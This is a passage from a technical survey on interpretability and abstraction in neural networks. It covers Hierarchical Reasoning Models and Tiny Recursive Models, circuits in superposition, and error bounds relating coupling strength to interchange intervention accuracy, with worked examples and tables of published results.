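The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) adds a second speed to the loop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, gave it a fast module with state $z_L$ and a slow module with state $z_H$. The fast module updates at every step:

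$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x).$$

After every $T$ steps, the slow module updates once:

$$z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L).$$

The network reads its answer from $z_H$ alone. Wang and colleagues intend the fast module to reach a local equilibrium before each slow update, which then starts it moving towards a different one. In the ideal case, $z_L$ at the end of a cycle depends only on $z_H$ and the input $x$, so we can eliminate it:

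$$z_H^{k} = F(z_H^{k-1};\, x).$$

This is what Iwasaki and Simon call equilibrating the fast variable, and it leaves a model with only the slow state.

Simon and Ando's aggregate variables change slowly because the links between blocks are weak. HRM's slow state changes slowly because the design updates it less often than the fast state. The coupling between the modules is not weak, since each module's state feeds directly into the other and nothing keeps a slow update small. A coarse description of HRM therefore depends entirely on whether the fast module settles.

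*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) argues that Wang and colleagues' network probably doesn't settle. Wang and colleagues illustrated settling with a run that had seven fast steps in each cycle, but their experiments used two. To get within 1% of the original distance from the settled state in two steps, each step would have to remove 90% of the remaining distance. Even in the longer run, the slow state was still changing noticeably at every step.

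HRM still did well on puzzles after training on about 1,000 examples. It solved 55.0% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus, and 40.3% of those in ARC-AGI-1, which require working out a rule from a few example grids. A transformer of the same size that answered in a single pass scored 0% and 21.0%, respectively.

In later experiments, repetition accounted for most of HRM's performance. ARC Prize (2025), in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, replaced HRM's two modules with a regular transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure. The transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM, although HRM used more computation. The *outer loop*, which feeds the whole model's state back in for another pass, mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled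 it.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), doubled the layers in the fast module, and got similar results. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), HRM and two plain looped transformers steadily corrected wrong cells over 16 steps, while models without the loop did not improve.

These comparisons don't prove that speed is irrelevant. ARC Prize also found that HRM did worse with more or fewer fast and slow steps than its usual two of each. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which uses one small network for both updates, kept two states and did much better than HRM on Sudoku-Extreme. With a single state its score fell. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, then got a single state to work by giving its coordinates, or *channels*, different speeds:

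| Model | Version | Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | Two states, one network | 87.4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Two states, separate networks | 82.4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Seven states | 77.6% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | One state | 71.9% |
| Simpler version | One state, many speeds | 91.2% |
| Simpler version | One state, one speed | 81.9% |
| Simpler version | One state, no averaging | 55.0% |

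Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets one state as the current answer and the other as the reasoning behind it, with no hierarchy between them. Using only one state removes a speed and also forces the network to store the answer and reasoning together, so the lower score could come from either change.

Glass and colleagues varied the speeds more directly. Their network computes a new output $o$ at each step, and channel $d$ moves only part of the way towards it:

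$$s_d \leftarrow (1-a_d)\,s_d + a_d\,o_d.$$

The rates $a_d$ range from 1, which copies the latest output, down to 1/49, which moves the channel about 2% of the way toward that output. The version with one speed uses 1/7 for every channel. Glass and colleagues trained each version twice, and both runs with many speeds beat both runs with one speed.

The network without averaging learned 99.3% of its training examples but solved only 55.0% of the test puzzles, so the slower channels seem mainly to prevent memorisation. Only the slower half of the channels feed into the answer. When all of them did, the average score across two runs fell to 86.9%, but one run still scored 90.5%, so the evidence for using only the slower half is weaker.

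This network is closer to the theory than HRM, because a slow channel moves by at most a seventh of the gap at each step. The slow channels can still strongly affect the fast ones, much like Ando and Fisher's systems with weak influence in only one direction. But 256 of the 512 channels at every position are slow, so an aggregate model that kept them all would be half the size of the original, which is too large for a simple high-level model.

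Puzzle scores also don't show whether the slow state is a good summary. A better test would be to swap the fast states of two runs that have the same slow state and input. If the slow state is a good summary, the output should hardly change.

### A slow path through the text

The slow variable can also change slowly along the text instead of across repeated steps. Gao (2026), in *Attention is just another name for coupling*, adds such a path to a small language model. The fast path uses ordinary causal attention. The slow path divides the text into blocks of $P$ consecutive tokens and averages the vectors in each:

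$$y_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=0}^{P-1} x_{kP+j}.$$

This mean is the block's aggregate variable. Attention layers process the means, and the result $\tilde y$ returns to the tokens of the next block:

$$x \leftarrow x + \tanh(\gamma)\,\mathrm{Norm}(W\tilde y).$$

With $P = 4$, the first four tokens receive nothing from the slow path, and the next four all receive the same vector. The slow signal can change at most once every $P$ tokens, so the ratio of speeds is $1/P$. Gao calls this ratio $\varepsilon$, but it is not the coupling strength. In the usual notation for fast and slow variables,

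$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \varepsilon\,g(x,y).$$

(Gao's equation has $\varepsilon$ on the left of the second equation, which would make $y$ the fast variable. The architecture itself makes $y$ slow.)

An earlier variant learned the slow state's decay rate during training, and the state's memory shrank to about two tokens. If a state keeps half of its contents at each token, a token ten places back contributes only 0.1% of its original contribution. The averaging prevents this because the slow signal cannot change within a block, whatever the weights.

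The number $\gamma$ controls a gate. It starts at zero, so the slow path has no effect until training opens the gate. After about 500,000 tokens, the gate was still almost shut, with $|\tanh(\gamma)|$ below 0.01. The model's prediction error was 2.231 nats per byte, compared with 2.238 for a version with the gate fixed at zero, a difference Gao considers noise.

The design prevents the slow state from speeding up, so that can't be why it failed. But the result comes from a single run of a model with 0.78 million parameters on a text of 222,000 characters. Gao suggests that the text had too few long-range patterns for a slow path to help, and that ordinary attention could already handle the model's short context.

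Gao's design also guarantees only that the slow part is slow, not that the fast part settles. The fast path takes a single step after each slow signal. Gao proves that if the fast part were a Markov process whose transition rates depend on $y$, and every state could reach every other, it would settle into its stationary distribution for that $y$. This distribution has the same role as the fixed proportions inside Simon and Ando's blocks. Gao states that a trained transformer block is not such a process.

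### Known modules with added links

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, tested whether an algorithm could find known modules as they added links between the modules. They generated data from three separate networks, each with 15 neurons per layer in its input, hidden and output layers. They trained a single network, with 45 neurons per layer, on all the data. Their algorithm grouped neurons with similar connections and recovered the three modules.

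Next, they added 1 to 10 bundles of connections between the three source networks and repeated the test. Each bundle joined a group of neurons in one network to a group in the next layer of another. The algorithm still found nearly the right groups with up to seven bundles, but not with eight or more.

Watanabe and colleagues drew the new weights from the same distribution as the original ones, so the added bundles changed the number of links between the networks but not their strength. The three separate networks had six bundles, one per network in each of the two gaps between layers. With seven bundles added, more ran between the networks than within them, yet the algorithm still recovered the groups.

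The algorithm only works when neurons in a group have similar connections, and it fails when two groups' connections become too alike, so finding the right modules is not evidence that they are weakly linked. Filan and colleagues also found real but strongly linked modules in ordinary image classifiers.

Watanabe and colleagues also tested whether networks with clearer modules make smaller errors on new data. With artificial data from three independent sources they often did, with a correlation of −0.58 at one typical setting. With real statistics on Japanese municipalities there was almost no correlation (−0.028).

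### Small circuits that share neurons

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) shows how to pack many small networks, or *circuits*, into a large network that has too few neurons to give each circuit its own, so the blocks overlap. The construction relies on only a few circuits being active for any one input. The original calculation of how errors grow over several layers was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) gives a corrected construction.

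Suppose a network with $D$ neurons per layer contains $T$ circuits with $d$ neurons per layer each, and $z$ circuits are active at once. The network stores $S$ copies of each circuit neuron and averages them to read its value. Two circuits share at most one copy of any circuit neuron, so one can disturb the other by at most $1/S$ of its own signal, which limits the coupling strength. Two randomly chosen circuits usually share no neurons, and the mean squared disturbance between them is $d/D$ of the squared signal.

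Errors in active circuits build up in two steps. At layer 1, the $z$ active circuits leak into the inactive ones. If the leaks are unrelated, their squares add up to about $zd/D$. At layer 2, the roughly $T$ inactive circuits leak some of this noise back into each active circuit, which gives a squared error of about

$$T \cdot \frac{d}{D} \cdot \frac{zd}{D} = \frac{zTd^2}{D^2}.$$

Each later layer adds the same amount again, so the typical error in an active circuit at layer $l$ is of order

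$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}} \qquad \text{for } l \ge 2.$$

Errors in inactive circuits don't accumulate. They stay at about $\sqrt{zd/D}$.

For example, suppose 2,000 circuits, each with 10 neurons per layer, share a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, and two of the circuits are active. Together, the circuits have twice as many neurons as the network. If the unknown constant in the formula is 1, the error is about 6% of the signal at layer 2, 19% at layer 10 and 35% at layer 32. The error grows as the square root of the depth, as the finite-depth decoupling error does when the layers don't magnify errors and the errors point in random directions.

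Without noise suppression, each layer would multiply the error by about $\sqrt{Td/D}$. In the example, that factor is 1.41, so the error would grow about 33,000-fold between layers 2 and 32.

The construction prevents this growth with the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input. It assumes that small disturbances can't switch on an inactive circuit. Neurons that no active circuit uses then output zero, so noise can pass only through the rest, which are a small part of the network if each circuit uses few neurons. In the example, with ten copies of each circuit neuron, they make up at most 2% of the network. The construction also changes which circuits share neurons from layer to layer, so that the same circuits don't keep disturbing each other.

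This is a nonlinear form of contraction, which removes small disturbances completely but may let large ones through. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) instead uses separate error-correction layers, which let a network of width $d$ imitate logic circuits of width roughly $d^{1.5}$ and any depth polynomial in the width.

*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tests the corrected construction in a network with hand-written weights, whose circuits rotate two-dimensional inputs. The construction works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below 0.004. The circuits together have more neurons than the network only when $T$ is greater than $D/d$, so both conditions can hold only if the network is more than 250 times as wide as a single circuit. Networks small enough to run on the experimenter's laptop allowed very little sharing of neurons between circuits.

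The construction shows that weak links can keep a description in terms of separate circuits accurate over many layers, but whether the links are weak enough can depend on the inputs. If all the circuits were active at once, the formula would give an error larger than the signal by layer 2. In the example, an interchange intervention that switches on a third circuit raises the typical error by about 22%.

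Each circuit's abstraction map averages the copies of its neurons. Because the circuits share neurons, these maps don't divide the network into the non-overlapping groups that a constructive abstraction requires. Changing coordinates doesn't help, because 2,000 circuits of 10 dimensions each can't all have separate subspaces in a 10,000-dimensional space.

Bushnaq and Mendel think real networks probably don't work exactly this way, and they don't know whether real data would make training favour circuits that are rarely active. About 20% of GPT-2's MLP neurons are active at a time, many more than in the corrected construction. *Circuits in Superposition 2* attributes this difference to the construction's use of single ReLUs to suppress noise, which combinations of active neurons could also do.

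The corrected post still tentatively predicts that each circuit in a real network uses only a small share of the neurons. It reports preliminary support from small trained networks with one computational layer. Their circuits used few neurons when the inputs contained noise, like the noise a later layer would receive, but not when the inputs were clean.

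## Error bounds for approximate causal abstraction

In Simon and Ando's theory, the aggregate model's error shrinks as the links between blocks get weaker, and Courtois later worked out how fast. Researchers have also proved error bounds for causal abstraction, but most of these bounds aren't derived from the coupling strength $\varepsilon$. To compare the two, we first need a version of causal abstraction that allows for error.

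### Two routes from an intervention to a prediction

In an exact abstraction, intervening on the network and summarising the outcome with $\tau$ must give the same result as translating the intervention with $\omega$ and running the high-level model. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) calls this "the fundamental rule of abstraction".

In an *approximate abstraction* the two routes may differ, but only by a limited distance. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, follow a 2020 paper by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern and average the distance $d$ over random interventions $i$ and inputs $u$:

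$$\mathbb{E}_{i,u}\Big[d\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{N}_i; u)),\ \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}; u)\big)\Big] \le \eta.$$

The error depends heavily on how we average, as the four-state example shows. Let the high-level intervention be "put the marker in $A$", and let the outcome be whether the marker is in $B$ some steps later. On the low level, we can carry out this intervention by putting the marker in $a_1$ or in $a_2$. If the distance is the difference between the two predicted probabilities, the aggregate model has these errors:

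| Way of combining a1 and a2 | Error after 2 steps | Error after 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Take the worse error | 0.0138 | 0.0144 |
| Average the two errors | 0.0136 | 0.0089 |
| Average the outcomes, then compare | 0.0002 | 0.0055 |

The last error is tiny after two steps because the aggregate model underpredicts for $a_1$ and overpredicts for $a_2$ by almost the same amount. This is reassuring only if $a_1$ and $a_2$ are used equally often in practice. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) therefore requires the modeller to specify how often each low-level version of an intervention occurs. For example, a model that uses total cholesterol has a smaller error if doctors change cholesterol only with diets that have similar effects on LDL and HDL.

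In this example, we can also bound the error by the coupling strength. While the marker is in the same block in both models, its chance of leaving at the next step is between 0 and $\varepsilon$ in each. The probability that the models first put the marker in different blocks at any given step is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, and their predictions after $t$ steps differ by at most $t\varepsilon$. The marker's actual chance of leaving is 0 or 0.02 and the aggregate model's is 0.01, so the two always differ by 0.01 and we can use that in place of $\varepsilon$. After 2 steps the bound is 0.02, close to the true worst case of 0.0138. After 32 steps the bound is 0.32 but the true worst case is only 0.0144, because the bound does not account for the settling inside the blocks.

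A small error can also mean that the high-level model has few causal relations that could be wrong. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) compares two abstractions of a model of smoking and lung cancer. One keeps smoking and a health variable, and has an error of about 0.385. The other has an error of zero because it has only one variable, and so no causal relations. In the addition network, the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer for a similar reason. The paper therefore also defines measures that count lost detail as error by translating the high-level result back into low-level terms.

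### Causal abstraction error and IIA

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, define the *causal abstraction error* (CAE) as

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P_I}\Big[D\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}),\ \tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{N}_i))\big)\Big],$$

where $P_I$ is the distribution from which they draw interventions and $D$ measures the disagreement on a chosen set of high-level variables. The definition also allows the worst case in place of the average, but they use the average in all their experiments. They can draw a high-level intervention and then a low-level one that matches it, or draw a low-level intervention and translate it upwards.

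Some of the interventions also put random values into the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. The high-level model doesn't include these parts, so its prediction stays the same, and any effect on the network's high-level variables counts as error. Suppose an explanation of the addition network includes only $L_1$ and $L_2$, but the network also passes part of the sum through a third location. Randomising that location changes the output and raises the CAE.

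We get IIA by making three choices in this definition. The interventions are interchange interventions on the parts that the explanation names, $D$ looks only at the output, and $D$ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. With these choices,

$$\mathrm{CAE} = 1 - \mathrm{IIA}.$$

A CAE that uses the absolute difference distinguishes small errors from large ones, unlike IIA. If the high-level model predicts 12, outputs of 11 and 6 have errors of 1 and 6. Méloux and colleagues point out that even a perfect IIA doesn't certify an abstraction, because intermediate variables may still be wrong.

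The broader test's random values can put the network into states it never normally reaches, so an abstraction that is accurate for all the network's normal states can still have a high CAE.

### Errors along a chain of abstractions

We may want to simplify a network in stages, for example from neurons to one number per block, and then from those numbers to an algorithm a person can follow. We need to know whether small errors in the two stages can add up to a large one.

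Rischel and Weichwald prove that they can't if we measure error by the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. To picture this distance, imagine that someone flips a fair coin and draws an outcome from one model on heads and from the other on tails. The information that the outcome gives about the coin is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and its square root is the distance. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no outcome in common. The error of an abstraction is the largest distance over all high-level interventions, and for a chain from $\mathcal{N}$ through $\mathcal{B}$ to $\mathcal{C}$,

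$$\mathrm{error}(\mathcal{N} \to \mathcal{C}) \le \mathrm{error}(\mathcal{N} \to \mathcal{B}) + \mathrm{error}(\mathcal{B} \to \mathcal{C}).$$

The proof combines the triangle inequality with the fact that summarising two distributions in the same way never moves them further apart.

With other measures, the total error can far exceed the sum of the errors of the individual steps. In one of the paper's examples, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. A modeller simplifies the model in two steps, ignoring first one air conditioner and then the other. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common way to compare distributions, the steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but together they have an error of 1.52. With both machines at their highest setting, the original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest value. The final model gives about 1% by the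 paper's formulas, although the paper prints 0.01%. With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and together they have an error of 0.37, less than the sum of the two.

Méloux and colleagues prove a similar result for the average error. They measure error by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. Their result also assumes that the distributions of interventions match across the levels. To see why, suppose $\mathcal{B}$ is completely wrong about 1% of the interventions in its test and right about the rest, so its average error is 0.01. If $\mathcal{C}$ matches $\mathcal{B}$ perfectly but every intervention on $\mathcal{C}$ corresponds to one in that 1%, the error from $\mathcal{N}$ to $\mathcal{C}$ is 1. Such a mismatch could easily happen if researchers tested the blocks on ordinary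 text and then used the high-level model to predict unusual interventions.

These results are of limited use for a forward pass without randomness, because the network and a high-level model such as $S_1 = x + y$ each give one definite value for each variable. The total variation or Jensen–Shannon distance between two definite values is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not, so an answer of 11 instead of 12 again counts as a complete failure. The distances can fall between 0 and 1 only where the models give probabilities, as a language model does for its next token.

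A distance based on the values themselves avoids this, and Rischel and Weichwald say the original definition of approximate abstraction uses one. They object that the modeller must then decide how much each high-level error matters while still looking for the high-level variables. Errors also add up only if the maps between levels never increase distances. If ten rooms are each off by 0.1 degrees, their mean is off by at most 0.1 degrees, but their sum can be off by 1 degree. The factor $K$ in the finite-depth decoupling bound accounts for the same kind of magnification.

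The additive results contain no $\varepsilon$, but they could be combined with a bound that does. If weak coupling keeps the error in going from neurons to blocks to at most 0.03, and tests put the error in going from blocks to the algorithm at 0.05, the total error is at most 0.08, provided that both steps use the same kind of error and cover the same interventions.

### Why tests of separate causal steps don't combine

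Zennaro and colleagues also prove that an abstraction can have zero error on the effects of $X$ on $Y$ and of $Y$ on $Z$, but still be wrong about the effect of $X$ on $Z$. This seems at first to contradict the additive results.

A simple example uses three binary variables. In the low-level model, $X$ is a fair coin, $Y$ copies $X$, and $Z$ is 1 if $X$ and $Y$ differ and 0 otherwise. The high-level model is the chain $X \to Y \to Z$, where $Y$ also copies $X$ but $Z$ is a fair coin whatever the value of $Y$.

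| We set | We observe | Low-level model | High-level model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | Y equals X | Y equals X | 0 |
| Y | Z | Z is 1 half the time | Z is 1 half the time | 0 |
| X | Z | Z is always 0 | Z is 1 half the time | 0.5 |

When we set $Y$, the coin $X$ still varies, so $Z$ is random. When we set $X$, $Y$ always equals $X$. The test of $Y$ on $Z$ misses the problem because $X$ also affects $Z$ through a path that bypasses $Y$.

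The additive results are consistent with the negative result because they apply to combining two abstractions, each already tested on whole models, whereas the negative result applies to joining two causal steps within one abstraction. Zennaro and colleagues prove that their measures also obey the additive rule.

Transformers have many paths like the one from $X$ to $Z$, because the residual stream carries information around every layer. Checking a high-level model one layer at a time is therefore not enough. We also have to test interventions on several variables at once and effects that skip layers. With ten high-level variables, there are 57,002 ways to choose one group to set and another to observe. Zennaro and colleagues suggest a much shorter list, which tests each variable only against its direct causes in the high-level model. In the coin example, that list consists of the two tests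 with zero error.

### Bounding the error by a training objective

Saulus and colleagues study how to learn a high-level model without starting from a proposed one. They describe a system with many observed variables and a few hidden *factors*. Each factor is a function of some observed variables, and observed variables affect one another only through the factors. In a network, the observed variables could be neurons, and a factor could be a quantity such as $x + y$ that many later neurons depend on.

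They prove that if a system has this form, the model of its factors is an exact abstraction. Ten neurons can affect a hundred later ones very strongly, as long as the effect depends only on a factor's value, so the links don't have to be weak. This is selective reading again, now proved for a whole class of systems. An intervention on one neuron becomes a change in the equations of the factors that depend on it, so the high-level intervention is more complicated than setting $S_1$ to 9.

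A learned model won't have exactly the right form, so Saulus and colleagues also bound its error. They assume that every learned function is *Lipschitz*, which means that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Let $r$ be the list of average squared errors in predicting the observed variables, and $\delta$ the list of average squared gaps between the two routes, one for each factor. Then

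$$\delta \le A\,r + B\,\delta,$$

where $A$ limits how much the prediction errors disturb each factor, and $B$ limits how much errors in earlier factors disturb later ones. No factor can influence itself, even indirectly, so some power $B^{\gamma}$ is zero, and substituting the inequality into itself gives a finite sum:

$$\delta \le \big(I + B + B^2 + \dots + B^{\gamma-1}\big)A\,r.$$

The finite-depth decoupling bound has the same form, with $1 + K + \dots + K^{L-1}$ in place of the matrices, but each new error in it comes from cutting a link rather than, as here, from an imperfect prediction.

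The training objective is the log-likelihood of the data, assuming normally distributed prediction errors. Up to an additive constant, it equals minus the sum of the squared prediction errors, each divided by twice its variance. The bound on the abstraction error is therefore a linear function of the objective, and the bound falls as training improves the predictions.

The bound can be very loose. For a chain of twelve factors with one observed variable before each, it allows a total squared gap of up to 8,190 times the total squared prediction error, even if every function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and so doesn't magnify errors. Most of this comes from a proof step that doubles the squared error at every factor. The theorem still gives a reason to expect better training to reduce the abstraction error, but the bound could be useless for a deep network.

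### From logit error to IIA

IIA depends only on the network's final answer, so a bound on IIA has to connect errors inside the network to changes in that answer. A network's *logits* are the scores it gives to the possible answers before turning them into probabilities, and its answer is the one with the highest logit.

Suppose a weakly coupled reference network agrees with the high-level model on every interchange intervention, and each of its logits differs from the real network's by at most $\delta$. Let $a$ be the reference's answer, $b$ any other answer, $r$ the reference's logits and $n$ the real network's. If $r_a - r_b > 2\delta$, then

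$$n_a \ge r_a - \delta > r_b + \delta \ge n_b,$$

so the real network also answers $a$. The answer can change only where the reference's two highest logits are within $2\delta$ of each other. Therefore

$$1 - \mathrm{IIA} \le \Pr[\,\text{reference margin} \le 2\delta\,],$$

where the *margin* is the gap between those two logits. If $\delta = 0.2$ and the margin is at most 0.4 in 5% of the interventions, IIA is at least 0.95. If the reference itself disagrees with the high-level model on another 3%, the guarantee falls to 0.92.

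We have to measure the margins during the interventions, because a network with large margins on ordinary inputs may have much smaller ones when half of its state comes from another input.

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves a version that allows a few large errors. If $M(t)$ is the share of interventions with a margin of at most $t$, and $D_2$ is the average squared change in the logits, added up over all of them, then for any positive $t$

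$$\mathrm{IIA} \ge 1 - M(2t) - \frac{D_2}{t^2}.$$

With $t = 0.2$, $M(0.4) = 0.05$ and $D_2 = 0.001$, IIA is at least 0.925. The last term of the bound covers cases where some logit changes by more than $t$, and it can be dropped if that never happens.

This version suits classifiers with a few answers better than language models. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible next tokens, so if every logit changes by 0.01, $D_2$ is about 5, and the last term exceeds 1 unless $t$ is more than 2.2. The version with a fixed $\delta$ needs a margin of only 0.02 in the same case.

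Asiaee uses the theorem to simplify networks by replacing a unit with either a constant or a linear function of the remaining units plus a constant. The constant cuts the unit's links, much like decoupling. The linear function is closer to aggregation, in which Simon and Ando replace each variable with a fixed share of its block's total. Both replacements produce a smaller network that we can compare with the original.

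If the logits are a linear function of the units in a layer, replacing unit $j$ by its mean adds

$$\mathrm{Var}(a_j)\,\|W_j\|^2$$

to $D_2$, where $a_j$ is the unit's activation and $W_j$ its outgoing weights. (When several units are replaced at once, correlations between them add further terms.) This is a kind of link strength that we can calculate before intervening on anything. It takes account of how much the unit varies on real inputs, which weights alone don't show.

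The product of a neuron's variance and its squared outgoing weights doesn't depend on arbitrary units of measurement. In a network with ReLU activations, we can multiply a neuron's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing what the network computes. The variance rises by a factor of 100 and the squared weights fall by the same factor, so the product stays the same. A coupling strength based only on the weights or only on the variances would change. When Asiaee rescaled networks at random, a method that ranks units by variance picked sets of units that overlapped about as much as random sets would.

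In an image classifier with 256 units before its output, Asiaee replaced the units with the lowest scores by their means and then ran 2,000 random interchange interventions per test:

| Units kept | Lowest-scoring units replaced by means | Randomly chosen units replaced | Units replaced by linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.858 | 0.723 | 0.388 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.538 | 0.282 |
| 25% | 0.483 | 0.378 | 0.217 |

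The figures are IIA, measured here as agreement between the original network and its reduced version rather than with an algorithm that a person proposed. Even with three quarters of the units left, the two networks disagreed on 14% of the interventions. The linear functions did worse than replacing units at random, although they can express more than constants can. Asiaee suggests that they overfit the data used to choose them. The closest counterpart to aggregation therefore did poorly, but its functions were fitted, and nobody had tested the network for weakly linked blocks.

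### Why a high IIA doesn't imply small errors

The argument from logits to IIA doesn't work in reverse, because IIA can be perfect even when $\delta$ is large. If the reference gives two answers logits of 5 and 0 and the real network gives them 50 and 0, the top answer is the same although one logit differs by 45.

It can also be perfect when an intermediate variable is wrong. In an example from Méloux and colleagues, the low-level model computes

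$$m = 2x, \qquad z = m + 3,$$

while the proposed explanation is

$$m = 3x, \qquad z = \tfrac23 m + 3.$$

In a source run with $x = 4$, $m$ is 8 in the low-level model and 12 in the explanation, but swapping each value into its own model gives $z = 11$ in both. Every other swap also agrees, because the second equation makes up for the error in the first. If we instead set $m$ to 6 in both models, the low-level model gives $z = 9$ and the explanation gives $z = 7$. Whether this counts as a serious mistake depends on the map $\tau$. If $\tau$ multiplies the low-level $m$ by 1.5, the explanation is correct, but we can run an interchange intervention without specifying $\tau$.

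Nor does a high IIA show that links are weak, since an abstraction can be exact without weak links.

### Putting coupling strength into the bound

Of the results so far, only the simple bound for the four-state example starts from $\varepsilon$, and none of the published ones bounds IIA by coupling strength. We can derive such a bound by combining the logit argument with the finite-depth decoupling bound, but it requires conditions beyond weak links.

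In the reference network, we should cut a link between blocks only if the high-level model lacks it. In the addition network, for example, we would cut a link from $z$ to $L_1$. We can't cut every link, because a network that adds $x$ and $y$ has to combine them somewhere. Then $\varepsilon$ is the most that the cut links can change any block in one layer, and $K$ is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify an existing error through the remaining links.

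An interchange intervention doesn't break the decoupling bound. Suppose that no block differs by more than $e_l$ between the real network and the reference after $l$ layers, whatever the input. If we now swap a whole block in both, the inserted vectors come from the same source input, so they also differ by at most $e_l$. The error then grows through the remaining layers as before. If the logits change by at most $\rho$ when no block changes by more than 1, then

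$$1 - \mathrm{IIA} \le \Pr\Big[\text{reference margin} \le 2\rho\,\varepsilon\,\frac{K^L - 1}{K - 1}\Big],$$

with $L$ in place of the fraction when $K = 1$. The limits $\varepsilon$ and $K$ have to hold for the states that swaps create as well as for ordinary ones.

With $\rho = 1$, keeping the logit error below 0.2 requires the following coupling strengths:

| Magnification per layer, K | Largest ε for 12 layers | Largest ε for 32 layers |
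|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| 1.1 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 0.0008 | 0.0000002 |

In experiments, skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B had a large effect on later layers, so trained transformers probably do not meet these limits throughout the network when the blocks are layers. The limits are more likely to hold for links that researchers chose because they look weak, or in the last part of the pass, where few layers remain to magnify an error.

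Courtois's bound for Simon and Ando's systems uses only the system's matrix and its blocks, so we can calculate it before running anything. We measure IIA afterwards, on a particular set of inputs. For the combined bound, we could in principle calculate $\varepsilon$, $K$ and $\rho$ from the weights and the range of possible states, but we have to run the reference network to find its margins.

Even when coupling is weak, we still have to run the network to check that it agrees with the high-level model. A network could have exactly the links that the high-level model has, so that $\varepsilon = 0$, and still compute $x \times y$ where the model has $x + y$. Simon and Ando don't face this problem because they derive the aggregate matrix from the system's equations, whereas the high-level model of a network is usually a researcher's guess.

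## Tests of interchange intervention accuracy as an error measure

Researchers usually check a proposed explanation of a network by measuring interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), but a high score is informative only if wrong explanations score badly. Méloux and colleagues tested whether they do on ten simulated systems with accepted explanations. One is a circuit that adds two 2-bit numbers, with a low-level model that has a value for every wire and a high-level model that has whole numbers and a rule for carrying. Another is the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor, which they simulated at the level of transistors, logic gates and instructions. Only one of the ten is a neural network, a transformer whose weights were compiled from a program rather than learned in training.

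For each system they also made deliberately broken versions, such as an adder with OR in place of exclusive or (XOR). They ran more than thirty metrics on the valid and broken versions. A good metric had to give a valid explanation an error of at most 0.10 and a broken one an error of at least 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Many of the metrics compare the two models' outputs on ordinary inputs or the information in their internal states, and none of these reliably separated valid explanations from broken ones. Causal metrics did better because two models can agree on every ordinary input and still respond differently to an intervention.

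Six smaller tests, each with one subtle flaw, separated the causal metrics from one another. A metric detects a flaw here if its scores for the valid and broken versions differ significantly over 100 runs:

| Flaw in the explanation | IIA | CAE, named parts only | CAE, left-out parts perturbed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a hidden resource | missed | missed | detected |
| Ignores a hidden backup path | missed | missed | detected |
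| Wrong intermediate value, corrected later | missed | detected | detected |
| Adds a causal link that doesn't exist | detected | detected | detected |
| Wrong only in states that no input produces | detected | detected | detected |
| Omits a causal link that does exist | missed | detected | detected |

Two of the IIA results are the opposite of what we would expect from its definition. In the last test, the system computes $m = 2x + 1$ and $y = 1.5m + 0.5$, while the explanation has $y = 3x + 2$ and no link from $m$ to $y$. If we copy $m = 9$ from a run with $x = 4$ into a run with $x = 1$, the system gives $y = 14$ and the explanation gives $y = 5$, so one swap exposes the error. In the test with unreachable states, the models differ only when an intermediate variable equals 1. Every input sets it to 0 or 2, so values copied from ordinary runs should never expose the error. These two results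 probably depend on how the benchmark carries out its swaps. The other three misses follow from the definition, because IIA compares only outputs and changes only the parts named in the explanation.

### Perturbing what the explanation leaves out

The hidden resource is part of a simulation of predators and prey. The explanation predicts the final populations from the initial ones, but the simulation also multiplies the final number of prey by $1 + \gamma r$, where $r$ is the amount of the resource and $\gamma$ is the strength of the link. The CAE of this explanation was near 0 without the extra perturbations and near 1 with them.

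In the backup-path test, the output is

$$y = m \lor (a \oplus b),$$

where the explanation includes $m$ but leaves out $a$ and $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the explanation is right. If we give them independent random values, they differ half the time, and the difference changes the output only when $m = 0$. With $m$ equally likely to be 0 or 1, a quarter of the perturbations therefore expose the hidden path.

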